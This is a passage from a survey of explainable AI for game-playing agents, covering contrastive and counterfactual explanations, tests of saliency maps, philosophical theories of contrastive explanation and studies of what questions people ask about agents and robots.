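
A stricter connection comes from logic. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, define an abductive explanation as a smallest set of features that guarantees the output as long as they keep their current values, whatever the others do. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of features that can change the output if they alone are free to vary. ("Smallest" means that no feature in the set is superfluous.)

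Suppose a Pac-Man agent flees left if it isn't immune and there is a ghost. Otherwise, it goes right if there is a pill and stands still if there isn't. If there is a pill, there is no ghost, and the agent is immune, it goes right. Changing either of two sets of features would change that action: the pill alone, or the ghost and the immunity together. The agent is also guaranteed to go right if there is a pill and no ghost, or if there is a pill and the agent is immune.

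Ignatiev and colleagues prove that every set of features that guarantees the action (an abductive explanation) shares at least one feature with every set that can change it (a contrastive explanation). If two such sets had no feature in common, we could change the action by varying the second while holding the first fixed, so the first would not guarantee the action. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, meaning sets that contain at least one feature from each contrastive explanation and would no longer do so if any feature were removed. Likewise, the contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones.

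It follows that a feature belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) explains. But a feature can have a nonzero attribution score without belonging to either kind. If the earlier agent is at (3, 4) instead of (1, 4), immunity still scores 4 with a baseline of zero. But twice the distance is now 6, which exceeds 5 on its own, so immunity is in neither kind of explanation. Scores from changing one feature at a time can have the opposite problem. In the example with the pill, removing only the immunity doesn't change the agent's action, and neither does adding only a ghost. A method that tests them separately could score both at zero, although together they decide whether the agent flees.

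Ignatiev and colleagues point out that the duality covers "why this and not something else?" but not "why this and not that?", which names a particular foil. If the foil is going left, only the set containing both the ghost and the immunity can bring it about. The absence of a ghost hits that set and guarantees that the agent won't go left, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent goes right, because the pill might disappear. The absence of a ghost rules out the foil without explaining the fact, as Elmo's hatred of tea does.

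Ignatiev and colleagues trained a model to tell images of real handwritten digits from generated ones. SHAP highlighted pixels at the edge of the picture but didn't show why they mattered. Listing the contrastive explanations showed that changing just one of these pixels could flip the prediction, because the generated digits often had stray grey pixels there. Across 100 images, an average of 40% of the pixels that SHAP scored highest also appeared in the smallest contrastive explanations, compared with about 8% by chance.

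These results concern which features change, not how far they change or whether the changed input could occur. Applying them also takes a lot of computation. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that finding a smallest hitting set is hard in general, though modern solvers manage it in practice. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) identifies more general limits. It divides counterfactual explanations into necessary and sufficient reasons, and shows that necessary reasons are short but may not exist, while sufficient reasons always exist but can be numerous, especially when features have many possible values. Both are usually intractable to compute. The problem becomes manageable for simple yes-or-no features, but a pixel can have 256 levels.

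### Attribution for one action against another

An attribution can have a foil too. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, remove one word i of a prompt and compute

S(i) = [q(fact) − q(fact without i)] − [q(foil) − q(foil without i)],

where q is the model's score for a possible next word. The result is high if the word i favours the fact over the foil. Given "Can you stop the dog from", the model GPT-2 predicts "barking". Ordinary attribution usually gives the most weight to the last word of the prompt, which explains only why the next word ends in "-ing". When the foil is "crying", the important word is "dog", and when it is "walking", the important word is "stop".

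In sentences where a grammar rule identifies the deciding word, contrastive scores picked out that word better overall than ordinary scores, which didn't always beat random ones. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction.

The same formula works for an agent's Q-values. In the last row of the SARFA table, the feature scores 0 when the foil is the second action and 3 when it is the third. By the same reasoning, the pawn on c6 is irrelevant for most foils but important for the move to b4.

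Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, apply the idea inside the network. The last layer of a classifier multiplies an internal list of numbers h by a list of weights w for each class, so the fact beats the foil when

(w_fact − w_foil) · h > 0.

Only the part of h that lies along w_fact − w_foil affects the comparison between fact and foil. Jacovi and colleagues keep only that part, then remove a feature and measure how much the fact's share of the combined probability of fact and foil falls. One of their models classifies a second sentence as following from a first, contradicting it, or doing neither. When the output was "follows", the overlap in the two sentences' words had an effect of 0.433 with "neither" as the foil, but only 0.006 with "contradicts". The Space Invaders agent of Olson and colleagues also applies a single final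 layer to 256 internal numbers, so the method should work on it too.

A contrastive attribution answers the same question as a counterfactual state, but it still gives only the location of the answer.

### Testing the claims that people draw from saliency maps

Greydanus and colleagues used their maps to infer the strategy of a Pong agent that often won with a shot its opponent couldn't return. While the agent was setting up this shot, the map highlighted little besides the agent's paddle, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the predictable movements of the ball and the opponent. But their method blurs only the latest frame, and the agent has a memory, so it might follow the ball closely and still barely react to the blur.

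In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how common such inferences are. They found 46 claims in 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain agents. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested three such claims themselves using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which researchers can set the position of every object. The game renders each frame from the changed state, which avoids the half-blurred images that an agent never sees in play. They computed saliency in three ways for each claim.

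In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, agents often dig a tunnel through one side. The tunnel tends to be bright on the saliency map, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and expected the bright region to follow the tunnel. The region grew fainter when the tunnel moved left and brighter when it moved right. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, did not mirror the map.

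In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by varying amounts, but the saliency of the score followed almost the same pattern each time. Correlations between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

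The last claim was that the Amidar agent watches for enemies that come close. In 1,000 recorded frames, saliency rose with distance for one enemy and fell for another, and both relationships were weak. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, distance had no detectable effect on saliency for any of the five.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. The evidence supports this, although it isn't equally damaging in all three cases. The Amidar map correctly highlighted the score, which surprisingly did affect how well the agent played when it was changed, but the map's brightness didn't indicate which changes would matter. In Breakout, they measured saliency but not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may aim only at tunnels on one side, or it may aim at all of them without the map showing it.

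Later work tested the maps themselves. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five methods on four games. They checked whether a map depends on what the agent has learned, and whether degrading the pixels the map marks as important affects the agent's output. Such tests remain uncommon. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes saliency maps for agents as mainly an exploratory tool and finds a lack of systematic, quantitative analysis.

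### Whether counterfactual states escape this criticism

A valid counterfactual state has a clear advantage over a heat map because it shows the result of an experiment, in which the agent acts differently when it receives the altered frame. The frames that Atrey and colleagues made in Toybox are similar to counterfactual states, except that a person chose the changes in advance instead of a program searching for changes that flip the action.

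Atrey and colleagues borrow the term "fat-hand" from research on causality for an intervention that is meant to change one thing but also changes something else that matters. A generator's changes are fat-hand interventions by design, because it learns which frames go with which actions in the recordings. If the agent mostly goes right when there is a pill on the right and no ghost, the generator may add a pill and remove the ghost in the same image. The agent's new action then shows that the two changes together were enough to alter its choice, but not whether either would have been enough alone.

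Undoing the changes individually and in combination would separate their effects. Two altered objects require four runs and five require 32, so this is practical only when the generator changes a few distinct things. It also requires editing single objects, which games like those in Toybox allow but generators usually don't.

Even a clean counterfactual result can be overinterpreted in the way Atrey and colleagues criticise. A frame without a ghost does not by itself show that the agent is afraid of ghosts, just as a bright tunnel on a saliency map does not show that the agent aims at tunnels. Both claims need support from experiments on other states.

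### Combining the two

The difference between a counterfactual state and its query state looks much like a saliency map, but its brightness shows how far each pixel's colour changed, not how strongly the agent responds to that pixel. If a ghost has moved, the difference has two bright patches, one of them in a corridor that was empty in the query state. Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues instead generate several counterfactuals for one input and score each feature by how often it changes. In the German credit data, the correlation between these scores and those of LIME or SHAP was below 0.25 when they used a method that favours varied counterfactuals.

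Feature attribution can also use counterfactual generation, through infilling. An earlier method by Dabkowski and Gal, described in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024), searches for the smallest region of an image that preserves a classifier's decision and the smallest region whose removal changes it. Both regions depend on what fills the removed part. A grey patch or a blur may change the decision just because it looks strange. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) therefore tries several fills, including plausible content from a generative network. In a photograph of a fish, the resulting map highlighted the net around it, which Dabkowski and Gal's map had missed.

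For an agent playing Pac-Man, replacing a ghost and the area around it with ordinary maze would produce both a saliency score and a candidate counterfactual state. But the generative network may paint the removed object back in. In Space Invaders, for example, the most plausible way to fill a gap in a row of enemies may be with another enemy.

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019) looks for the fewest regions of a photograph that must be replaced with regions from a real image of another class to change the classifier's prediction. At each step, the search tries every pair of locations, one from each image, and keeps the swap that most increases the probability of the other class. With 49 regions per image, the first step would involve 2,401 pairs.

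The search may swap a bird's wing for another bird's head, from which a viewer learns little. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) require both regions to show the same part, and they draw on several images of the other class. Their swaps were 27% more consistent in matching parts than those of a competing method, and the search was about ten times faster. A related method, SCOUT, avoids the search. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes SCOUT as deriving a single region from the attribution maps for the two classes, which also limits it to one edit.

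Swapping image patches might work better for Atari games than for photographs, because in Pac-Man the maze stays in place and a ghost looks much the same in every frame. Swapping patches at the same position would keep the objects sharp, but it could cut a ghost in half or produce two Pac-Men, so the results would need checking.

SAFE-RL, Samadi and colleagues' method, goes furthest in combining counterfactual generation with feature attribution. Its generator receives a saliency map, and its training penalises changes outside the salient regions. Errors in the map therefore affect the counterfactuals. If the map misses an object that matters, changing that object is penalised almost as heavily as changing the background, which pushes the generator to flip the action some other way. A contrastive attribution could at least give the generator a separate map for each foil.

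Training the generator with the map makes its changes fall inside the map's bright area. A viewer might mistake this for confirmation from a separate method, even if the map is wrong. A fairer check would be to train a second generator without the map and see whether it changes the same objects.

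## Why explanations are held to be contrastive

Any explanation of an agent's action, including a saliency map or a counterfactual state, must leave out most of what led to it. David Lewis's *Causal Explanation* (1986) describes a car crash whose causes include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, but also the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's grandmother. Nobody could list every cause, and some philosophers and psychologists argue that people use a contrast to choose among them. Researchers in explainable AI have adopted this argument.

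One example of a late arrival at work is enough to compare the theories. Anna starts at nine and usually catches the eight o'clock bus, which takes 40 minutes. On Tuesday she caught it as usual, but it broke down for half an hour and she arrived at ten past nine. Ben's bus, on another route, broke down for just as long, but he starts at half past nine and was on time.

### What a foil rules out

"Why was Anna late?" doesn't specify what might have happened instead. She could have arrived on time, gone home when her bus broke down, or never set out. Alan Garfinkel, in *Forms of Explanation* (1981), called a specific foil a "limited negation" because it picks out one of the many ways the fact could have failed to occur. The breakdown is a good answer if the foil is arriving on time. But it would have been a reason to go home, so if that is the foil, Anna might instead mention a meeting she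 couldn't miss.

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen made the alternatives part of the question itself. He held that a why-question asks why P is the case "in contrast to (other members of) X", where X is a set of alternatives (quoted in Shan, *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*). For "Why was Anna late?", the set might contain her being late, on time or absent, which makes it a question about her morning. The set might instead contain each of her colleagues being late, which makes it a question about what sets her apart from them.

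Lewis proposed that an explanation of why P happened rather than Q should give information about the history of P that would not also have applied to the history of Q, if Q had happened instead. For example, he visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford or Uppsala, because a university there invited him. He also likes places with good friends and plenty of trains, but that doesn't explain the choice, because it would have been part of the story wherever he had gone. In Anna's case, the explanation should mention the breakdown but not that she caught the eight o'clock bus, because she would have done that on a punctual day too.

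Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, objects that Lewis's test counts too many causes as explanations when the fact and the foil could both have happened. If Anna's and Ben's buses both broke down but only Anna was late, the breakdown of Anna's bus passes the test, because it made her late and wouldn't have made Ben late, since he was on a different bus. But it doesn't explain why Anna was late and Ben wasn't, because Ben's bus broke down too.

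Lipton's difference condition, published in 1990, requires an explanation to cite a cause of the fact that has no corresponding event in the history of the foil's not happening. Anna's breakdown cannot explain why she was late and Ben wasn't, because his morning included a breakdown too. Her nine o'clock start can, because nothing in his morning corresponds to it. If we instead ask why she was late on Tuesday but not on Monday, the breakdown can explain the difference and the nine o'clock start cannot, because she started at nine on both days but the bus broke down only on Tuesday.

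Lipton points out that this is the logic of a controlled experiment, and he thinks comparing Anna with Ben is a way of asking what would have been different earlier if she had been on time. Without a foil, that question is too vague to answer, because the bus might have kept running, she might have taken an earlier one, or her shift might have started later. Comparing her with Ben holds fixed everything the two cases share, including things the questioner doesn't know they share. Lipton's practical example is a car that belches black smoke. A complete list of causes would include many that the engine needs to run at all, so the owner does better to ask why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

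Lewis and Lipton disagree about how to imagine that something had turned out differently. Lewis normally keeps the past as it was and supposes a small violation of the laws of nature just before the event. Lipton keeps the laws and lets the past change. Both procedures have counterparts in work on agents. COViz, the motorway display, keeps the state and forces the agent to take an action its policy would not have chosen. Explanations that use counterfactual states keep the policy, which corresponds to the laws, and change the state that led to the action.

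### How people select a cause

The psychologists Cheng and Novick (1991) observe that investigators of a plane crash might blame pilot error or a broken component but would hardly blame gravity, although the plane couldn't have crashed without it. People treat gravity as a condition that made the crash possible and reserve the word "cause" for factors such as pilot error.

According to Germund Hesslow, whose main paper on the subject appeared in 1988, people explain an event by comparing it with a case in which it didn't happen. Anything the two cases share can't explain the difference between them. Gravity doesn't explain why a plane crashed, because it also acts on planes that land safely. Similarly, Anna's 40-minute bus ride doesn't explain why she was late, because it takes just as long on days when she is punctual.

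Denis Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, restates the theory he had developed from Hesslow's work in 1988 and 1990. In his view, every why-question has an implicit "rather than", and shared factors become background that needs no mention. He adds that an explanation is part of a conversation, so it should be probably true, informative, relevant and clear. When Anna's manager asks why she was late, she can answer "my bus broke down". If Ben asks, knowing that buses broke down all over town, he learns nothing from that answer, and Anna should say instead that she starts half an hour before him.

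Hilton had earlier worked out a closely related idea with Ben Slugoski. Their *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution* (1986) argues that people pick out abnormal conditions as causes because an abnormal condition both makes a difference to the outcome and sets the case apart from the usual run of cases. The experiments in *Attribution in conversational context* (1993) on how people fit explanations to what the questioner already knows also supported this view. In Cheng and Novick's rival account, a cause is a factor that goes together with the effect across the cases people have in mind, whether or not it is abnormal. The two theories give the same answer for gravity and for Anna's bus.

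McGill and Klein (1993) separate two kinds of reasoning that the other theories tend not to distinguish. In contrastive reasoning, people compare the event with other cases and note what is distinctive about it. In counterfactual reasoning, they take a candidate cause and ask whether the event would have happened without it. Mandel (2003) describes a strong version of the view that counterfactual thoughts serve as tests of suspected causes. In McGill and Klein's two experiments, people were more likely to reason contrastively when nobody had suggested a cause, but might reason counterfactually when asked to judge a particular one. For example, a manager with no idea why Anna was late would think about her other mornings, while one who had heard about the bus would try to imagine the morning without the breakdown.

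### Miller's review and his formal definition

Tim Miller brought this literature to computer scientists in his 2019 review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. He thought that most researchers on explainable AI were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and that they should look at how people explain things to each other. The review concludes that people ask only for contrastive explanations and may be "cognitively wired" to process them. It adds that contrastive explanations are practical because someone who knows how two cases differ can explain the contrast without knowing all the causes of either.

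The claim that why-questions are contrastive became stronger as it passed from philosophy into AI research. Miller and colleagues write in *Explainable AI* (2017) that most scholars in the field regard all why-questions as contrastive. Lipton says only that many are. Lewis treats contrastive questions as one way to indicate what information is wanted, and plain why-questions as another kind. Shan lists several philosophers who deny that any explanation is fundamentally contrastive.

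The practical reason doesn't always hold either. Lipton notes that an ordinary explanation of why the mercury in a thermometer rose would show why it didn't fall, but probably not why it didn't break the glass, because it would assume that the glass stayed whole. Answering a contrastive question can therefore require a cause that an otherwise complete explanation leaves out.

In *Contrastive Explanation*, first circulated in 2018 and published in a journal in 2021, Miller turns the idea into a formal definition. He uses structural models, in which an equation for each variable gives its value in terms of the others. A model of Anna's morning needs one main equation,

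arrival = departure + ride + delay,

and a rule that she is late if she arrives after nine. To ask "what if?", we set a variable by hand and recompute the rest. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl had already used such models to define causes. In simple cases like this one, a value is a cause if changing it would have changed the outcome.

Miller's definition uses two values of the same variable, or of the same group of variables. In outline, the pair (X = x, X = x′) explains why P occurred rather than Q when:

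- X = x is at least part of a cause of P in the actual situation
- X = x′ would be at least part of a cause of Q in a hypothetical situation where we had intervened
- the two settings have no values in common.

A delay of 30 minutes against no delay is such a pair. So is a ride of 40 minutes against one of 20, since with the shorter ride Anna would have arrived at ten to nine despite the breakdown. What the questioner knows can sometimes determine which pair to use in the explanation. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, on which Miller builds, a fact the person already takes for certain cannot be an explanation. If the manager knows how long Anna's bus takes but not that it broke down, only the breakdown can serve as one.

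For an agent, X could be the part of the frame that a generator changes, and the policy could be the equation. If the generator removes the ghost and also recolours a wall that the agent ignores, the image does not meet the definition, because the wall's colour is not part of any cause.

*Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) finds that Halpern and Pearl's original definition of an explanation gives counterintuitive results in many standard examples, and that Miller's definition, which builds on it, makes the problem worse. The paper fixes this with two variants based on newer definitions of a non-contrastive explanation. Both keep Miller's basic structure, so the problem lies in the underlying account of causes rather than in the idea of pairing a fact with a foil.

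### The argument for counterfactual states

The case for showing people counterfactual states usually appears in a sentence or two. Browne and Swift, for example, say that counterfactual explanations embody Miller's principles and are, "most strikingly", contrastive. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) calls such explanations "human-friendly" because they mimic the ones people give. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

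1. When people ask why an agent did something, they have a foil in mind.
2. A good answer cites the difference between the fact and the foil.
3. A counterfactual state displays that difference.
4. So people will prefer counterfactual states to other explanations.

### Does every why-question have a foil?

The usual evidence that explanations are contrastive is that a question's meaning can change with its foil, the alternative being compared. Khalifa, a self-described "card-carrying" contrastivist, points out that explaining why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry is different from explaining why she did well in chemistry rather than biology. This shows that many questions, though not necessarily all, are ambiguous until someone supplies a foil.

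Paul Markwick's counterexample, which Shan discusses, is a sample of copper that burns green. Someone might want to know what makes the flame green without wondering why it wasn't yellow. One could reply that the foil is simply a flame that isn't green, but Gijsbers (2018) thinks this reply serves only to save the contrastive theory. Michael Strevens adds that every explanation of an event would then have to include why the event didn't fail to occur, which ordinary explanations don't seem to need.

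Other critics accept that people ask contrastive questions but reduce them to ordinary ones. Dennis Temple takes "why P rather than Q?" to mean "why P and not Q?". An agent can take only one action at a time, so on this reading an explanation of why Pac-Man went left would also explain why he didn't go right or stand still. But these foils may need different answers, as in the earlier example, where one answer was a ghost and the other a pill. David-Hillel Ruben says that we must explain P and also why P "eclipses" Q. This doesn't work for Anna and Ben, because Anna's lateness didn't prevent Ben's.

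Christopher Hitchcock reads "why P rather than Q?" as "why P, given that either P or Q?", which Shan considers the most promising way to reduce contrastive questions to ordinary ones. Jacovi and colleagues do something very similar when they measure the fact's share of the combined probability of fact and foil. But Hitchcock's question still depends on what Q is, so his reduction gives the designer of an explanation no reason to ignore the foil. Gijsbers suggests a compromise in which a contrastive explanation is a partial explanation of an ordinary fact. A complete explanation, which nobody ever gives, would have to cover every possible foil.

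For agents, chance is a bigger problem than these reductions. Lewis argues that we can explain a chance event by describing what led up to it, but can never explain why it happened rather than another possible outcome, because the same history would have led up to either. Suppose a stochastic policy goes left with a probability of 60% and right with 40%. A ghost on the right may explain why left was the more likely action. But if the agent goes left, nothing in the state explains why it went left rather than right on this occasion. A computer picks the action with a pseudo-random number, so there is a difference in the history, but people would learn little from knowing the number. A counterfactual state instead shows what would have made right the more likely action, and its caption should make that clear.

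Hilton distinguishes explaining why a single event happened from attributing a disposition, such as helpfulness, to someone. In his example, Paul helps Linda. Almost everyone else who knows her helps her too, and Paul helps almost everyone, but he has hardly ever helped Linda before. People mostly explain this act by the occasion, because that is what differs from the past. They would probably still call Paul helpful, because he is the common factor in many acts of helping.

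Huber and colleagues asked participants to name the objects that mattered most to each Pac-Man agent's strategy, which is a question about the agent's dispositions. On Hilton's theory, people would answer such a question by looking for what many cases have in common, so a single contrast is poorly suited to answering it. The theory also fits the suggestion that people found the flawed Space Invaders agent by noticing that its ship stayed still in image after image. If so, the images helped because viewers could see what they had in common, not because each one answered a contrastive question.

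### Is the nearest change the cause people would choose?

Lipton admits that fact and foil nearly always differ in more than one way, and leaves open which difference to cite. Lewis lists some things people may want from an explanation, such as the most remarkable part of the event's history, the part someone could remedy or deserves blame for, or the least obvious part. Only some of these relate to how small a change would have been enough to produce the foil instead.

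Anna arrived ten minutes late after a breakdown that took 30 minutes to repair. The smallest change in minutes that would have made her punctual is a 20-minute repair or an earlier bus, at ten to eight. Removing the breakdown would be a change of 30 minutes, but most people would still cite it as the reason, because it was abnormal. Her manager might point to the earlier bus instead, because Anna can control when she leaves.

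Scaling each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, as Wachter and colleagues do, can make this worse. If Anna's bus breaks down on one day in fifty, the median absolute deviation of the delay is zero. Any change to the delay then counts as infinitely large, or as very large if the software replaces the zero with a small number. The search will therefore avoid changing the delay, even though it is the one abnormal feature and removing it would only restore an ordinary morning.

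A designer could fix this particular problem by penalizing changes less when they return a feature to its usual value. The person would have to specify which features they can control or regard as blameworthy. Showing several counterfactual states that make different changes, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, also helps because it lets people do some of the selecting themselves.

### Contrastive and counterfactual are different properties

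Many researchers use "contrastive" and "counterfactual" interchangeably, so it is easy to miss the step from saying that people want the difference between fact and foil to saying that they should be shown a counterfactual state. The 2020 framework, for instance, applies the label "contrastive explanation" to any answer to "How could I alter the data to get outcome X?".

An explanation can be contrastive without being counterfactual. For example, "Pac-Man went left rather than right because there were four pills on the left and one on the right" gives a difference between a fact and a foil, but it describes only the actual maze. It doesn't specify what change would have made him go right, and adding three pills on the right might not have been enough.

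A claim can also be counterfactual without being contrastive. "Even without the ghost, Pac-Man would have gone left" is a counterfactual claim about the agent, and it is useful if someone suspects that he went left because of the ghost. But it doesn't say why he went left rather than right or anywhere else.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that the distinction blurs when there are only two possible outcomes. If a bank can only approve or refuse a loan, any change that alters the decision produces the only possible foil. When Pac-Man has five possible actions, a change that stops him from going left might make him stand still, which doesn't help someone who expected him to go right. A method that accepts any other action may therefore produce counterfactual states that aren't contrastive in the sense the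 questioner needs.

A counterfactual state for the right foil combines the two properties, but it doesn't fit Lipton's theory perfectly. Lipton says the difference condition works smoothly only when both cases are real, like Anna's morning and Ben's. The particle that a field pushes off its straight path has no second real case to compare it with, and a generated frame isn't a real case either. Lipton suggests adding a counterfactual element to cover such examples but doesn't develop the idea. A frame retrieved from the agent's recordings would be a second real case, but it would rarely be close enough to the query state.

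### Whose foil?

Even if people's own explanations are contrastive, they may not prefer counterfactual images, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do. Anna says "my bus broke down" and leaves the rest of the comparison unsaid. With a counterfactual state, viewers get two whole frames and have to find the difference themselves. Miller made a similar complaint about AI systems that answer a contrastive question with two complete explanations, one for the fact and one for the foil. Highlighting the changed parts helps if the highlights are reliable.

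The argument also assumes that the foil is the one the person had in mind. If the software picks the foil, Lipton's and Hilton's theories give no reason to expect that the answer will satisfy the person. Lewis says of explanations in general that no amount of correct information will satisfy someone if it addresses the wrong questions.

The obvious remedy is to let people choose the foil, which generators that take the counterfactual action as an input already allow. But viewers then need to know which actions the agent could have taken. If they can't or don't want to choose, the work on abnormal conditions suggests contrasting the action by default with what the agent usually does in similar states. That would suit someone who asks because the agent's unusual behavior surprised them.

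Some people expect the agent to do what they would have done themselves. For such cases, *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions* argues that the foil should represent the decision-maker's own reasoning, which it considers closer to what the social scientists meant. A system would then have to predict what each person would have chosen, or ask for their choice before showing the agent's. Asking is more reliable, and with five possible actions it takes one click.

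## Evidence on whether people prefer and benefit from contrastive explanations

Asking people for their own choice before showing them the agent's is worth the extra click only if the contrast helps them. Researchers who build explanation tools often assume that it does, but each claim they make for these explanations needs its own evidence. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, for instance, calls counterfactual explanations intuitive and user-friendly, and says they can improve people's understanding of agents and support their decisions.

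When a self-driving car brakes on an open road, we can record what a passenger asks, how highly she rates the answer, whether she can then predict when the car will brake again, and whether she takes the wheel at the right moments. These measures can easily diverge. For example, she might rate a short answer highly even though it doesn't help her predict what the car will do next.

The comparison group matters as much as the measure. If the comparison group gets no explanation, any benefit of a contrastive explanation may come from the extra information. If it gets a long account of every cause, the benefit may come from brevity. Few experiments come close to a clean test, which would give both groups the same information in about the same number of words and change only whether the explanation contrasts the fact with a foil.

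### What people ask

In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017) had ten pairs of students watch a 16-minute recording of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players build armies and fight. The students knew the game, but none studied computer science. The researchers told them that one player was a flawed AI, though both were human professionals. The pairs asked 202 questions aloud as they tried to make sense of the supposed AI's decisions.

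In *How the Experts Do It*, Dodge, Penney and colleagues (2017) studied professional commentators, who have to guess what their audience wants to know. The researchers took 1,024 explanations from ten tournament games between human players and sorted them by the question each answered.

| Question | Students' questions | Commentators' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening, or what did the player do? | 73% | 58% |
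| What could happen, or what could the player have done? | 8% | 37% |
| How should one play? | 4% | 23% |
| Was that a good move? | 4% | 11% |
| Why did the player do that? | 7% | 3% |
| Why didn't the player do something? | 3% | 1% |

(One explanation could answer several questions, so the last column adds up to more than 100%.)

These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that people mainly want to know why an agent did one thing rather than another. But they come from few people, and one pair asked 89 of the 202 questions, including 13 of the 21 that began with "why". Five pairs asked no why-questions.

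Dodge and colleagues contrast the commentators' 3% with the 19% of people (about 48 of 250) who wanted a why explanation in an earlier study by Lim and Dey. The two figures aren't comparable, because 3% is a share of explanations and 19% is a share of people. Half of the student pairs asked "why" at least once.

The commentators also had little time, and explaining why a player did something meant connecting the present with an earlier moment while new events kept interrupting them. Dodge and colleagues think they often settled for describing what had just happened and what it could lead to. "What could happen" came up 14 times as often as "why did". If commentators know their audience, viewers of a fast game may care more about where an action leads than about what would have changed it. That would favour showing counterfactual outcomes over counterfactual states.

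Some questions outside the "why didn't" row are also contrastive, so the figure in that row is only a minimum for contrastive questions. A student who noticed a large number of one unit asked, "Why do you need so many?", which implies a smaller number as the foil. But another asked, "What was the point of that?", which asks for a purpose and has no obvious foil.

About half of the students' why-questions followed an unexpected event or the absence of an expected one. Nine of the "what" questions were also reactions to something odd, such as "Wow, what is happening?"

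People have a similar mix of questions for robots. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people short videos and written reports of robots doing housework, and collected 1,893 questions. The instructions asked for questions that would require the robot to explain itself and its behaviour, which should have encouraged "why" questions. Even so, the most common questions were about the details of how the robot had carried out the task (21.4%), what it was capable of (12.6%) and how well it had done (10.7%).

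The participants also rated how important it was for a robot to be able to answer each question. Why-questions had the second-lowest average of the twelve categories. Questions about how the robot would handle hypothetical situations and how it made sure it was acting correctly ranked highest. Most of the robots did their jobs without trouble, which left little to surprise participants, so a study of robots that kept making mistakes might produce a different ranking.

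The interest in hypothetical situations is encouraging for work on counterfactual states, because both concern what a policy would do if the situation changed. But a user who asks "what would you do if a child ran into the kitchen?" supplies the change and wants to know the action, whereas a counterfactual state starts from the action and supplies a change that would lead to it. The user's question is also much easier to answer when a simulator can set up the scene, since it takes only one run of the policy.

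The evidence looks different for planning systems. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) cites several studies in which people's questions about plans were contrastive. This may be because someone who doubts a plan often already has another one in mind as a foil. The review describes software that turns the foil in the person's question into a constraint, such as "use the other route", has the planner solve the problem again, and compares the new plan with the old one.

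There is good evidence that people ask contrastive questions once they have an alternative in mind, but little evidence that all, or even most, of their questions about an agent are contrastive.

### Which explanations people rate highest

Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked 698 people in the United States to rank six explanations of an automated decision. Each person read about one case, such as a refused loan, a late arrival or a film recommendation. One of the six, the complete explanation, listed all the causes. Three shorter ones were contrastive, comparing the person with someone who had received the opposite decision, with their own past, or with a hypothetical version of themselves. The last two pointed to people who had received the same decision.

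Overall, the complete explanation ranked first on every measure, including trust, usefulness and understandability. The hypothetical, or counterfactual, explanation ranked second to last for sufficiency and understandability. Researchers recommend this format because it is supposed to come naturally to people, so this is a poor result.

For the refused loan, however, the counterfactual explanation and the comparison with a successful applicant were the most popular. For the late arrival, a comparison with the usual journey did about as well as the complete explanation, and for a medical risk, so did a comparison with a person who wasn't at risk.

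The participants' comments suggest that they weren't mainly judging the contrast. Three quarters of them wrote about general properties, most often using the words "easy" and "clear", while only 77 of the 698 mentioned a type of comparison. Another 135 mentioned a particular feature, often because they already believed it was decisive. One person wrote that "not being employed is the most critical problem" for a loan. People could therefore have preferred an explanation because it named the feature they expected, whether or not it compared anything. The complete explanation was also longer and gave more causes, so the study can't separate the effect of contrast from the effect of detail.

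Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, ran into the same difficulty from the other side. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. These agents choose their actions using explicit goals, conditions and preferences, so software can list the reasons for an action instead of having to guess at them. In Winikoff's example, an agent gets its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and makes coffee. Asked why it got its own card, it gives six reasons:

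- it wants kitchen coffee
- it has a card of its own
- a staff card is available
- Ann, whose office has better coffee, is out
- it prefers its own card to a colleague's
- it prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from the shop

When asked why it got its own card rather than a colleague's, the agent gives only two reasons: that it has a card and that it prefers to use it. The explanation leaves out any reasons that also apply to the foil, here the colleague's card, so a contrastive explanation can never be longer than the full one. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated agents, as full explanations grew beyond ten reasons, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length.

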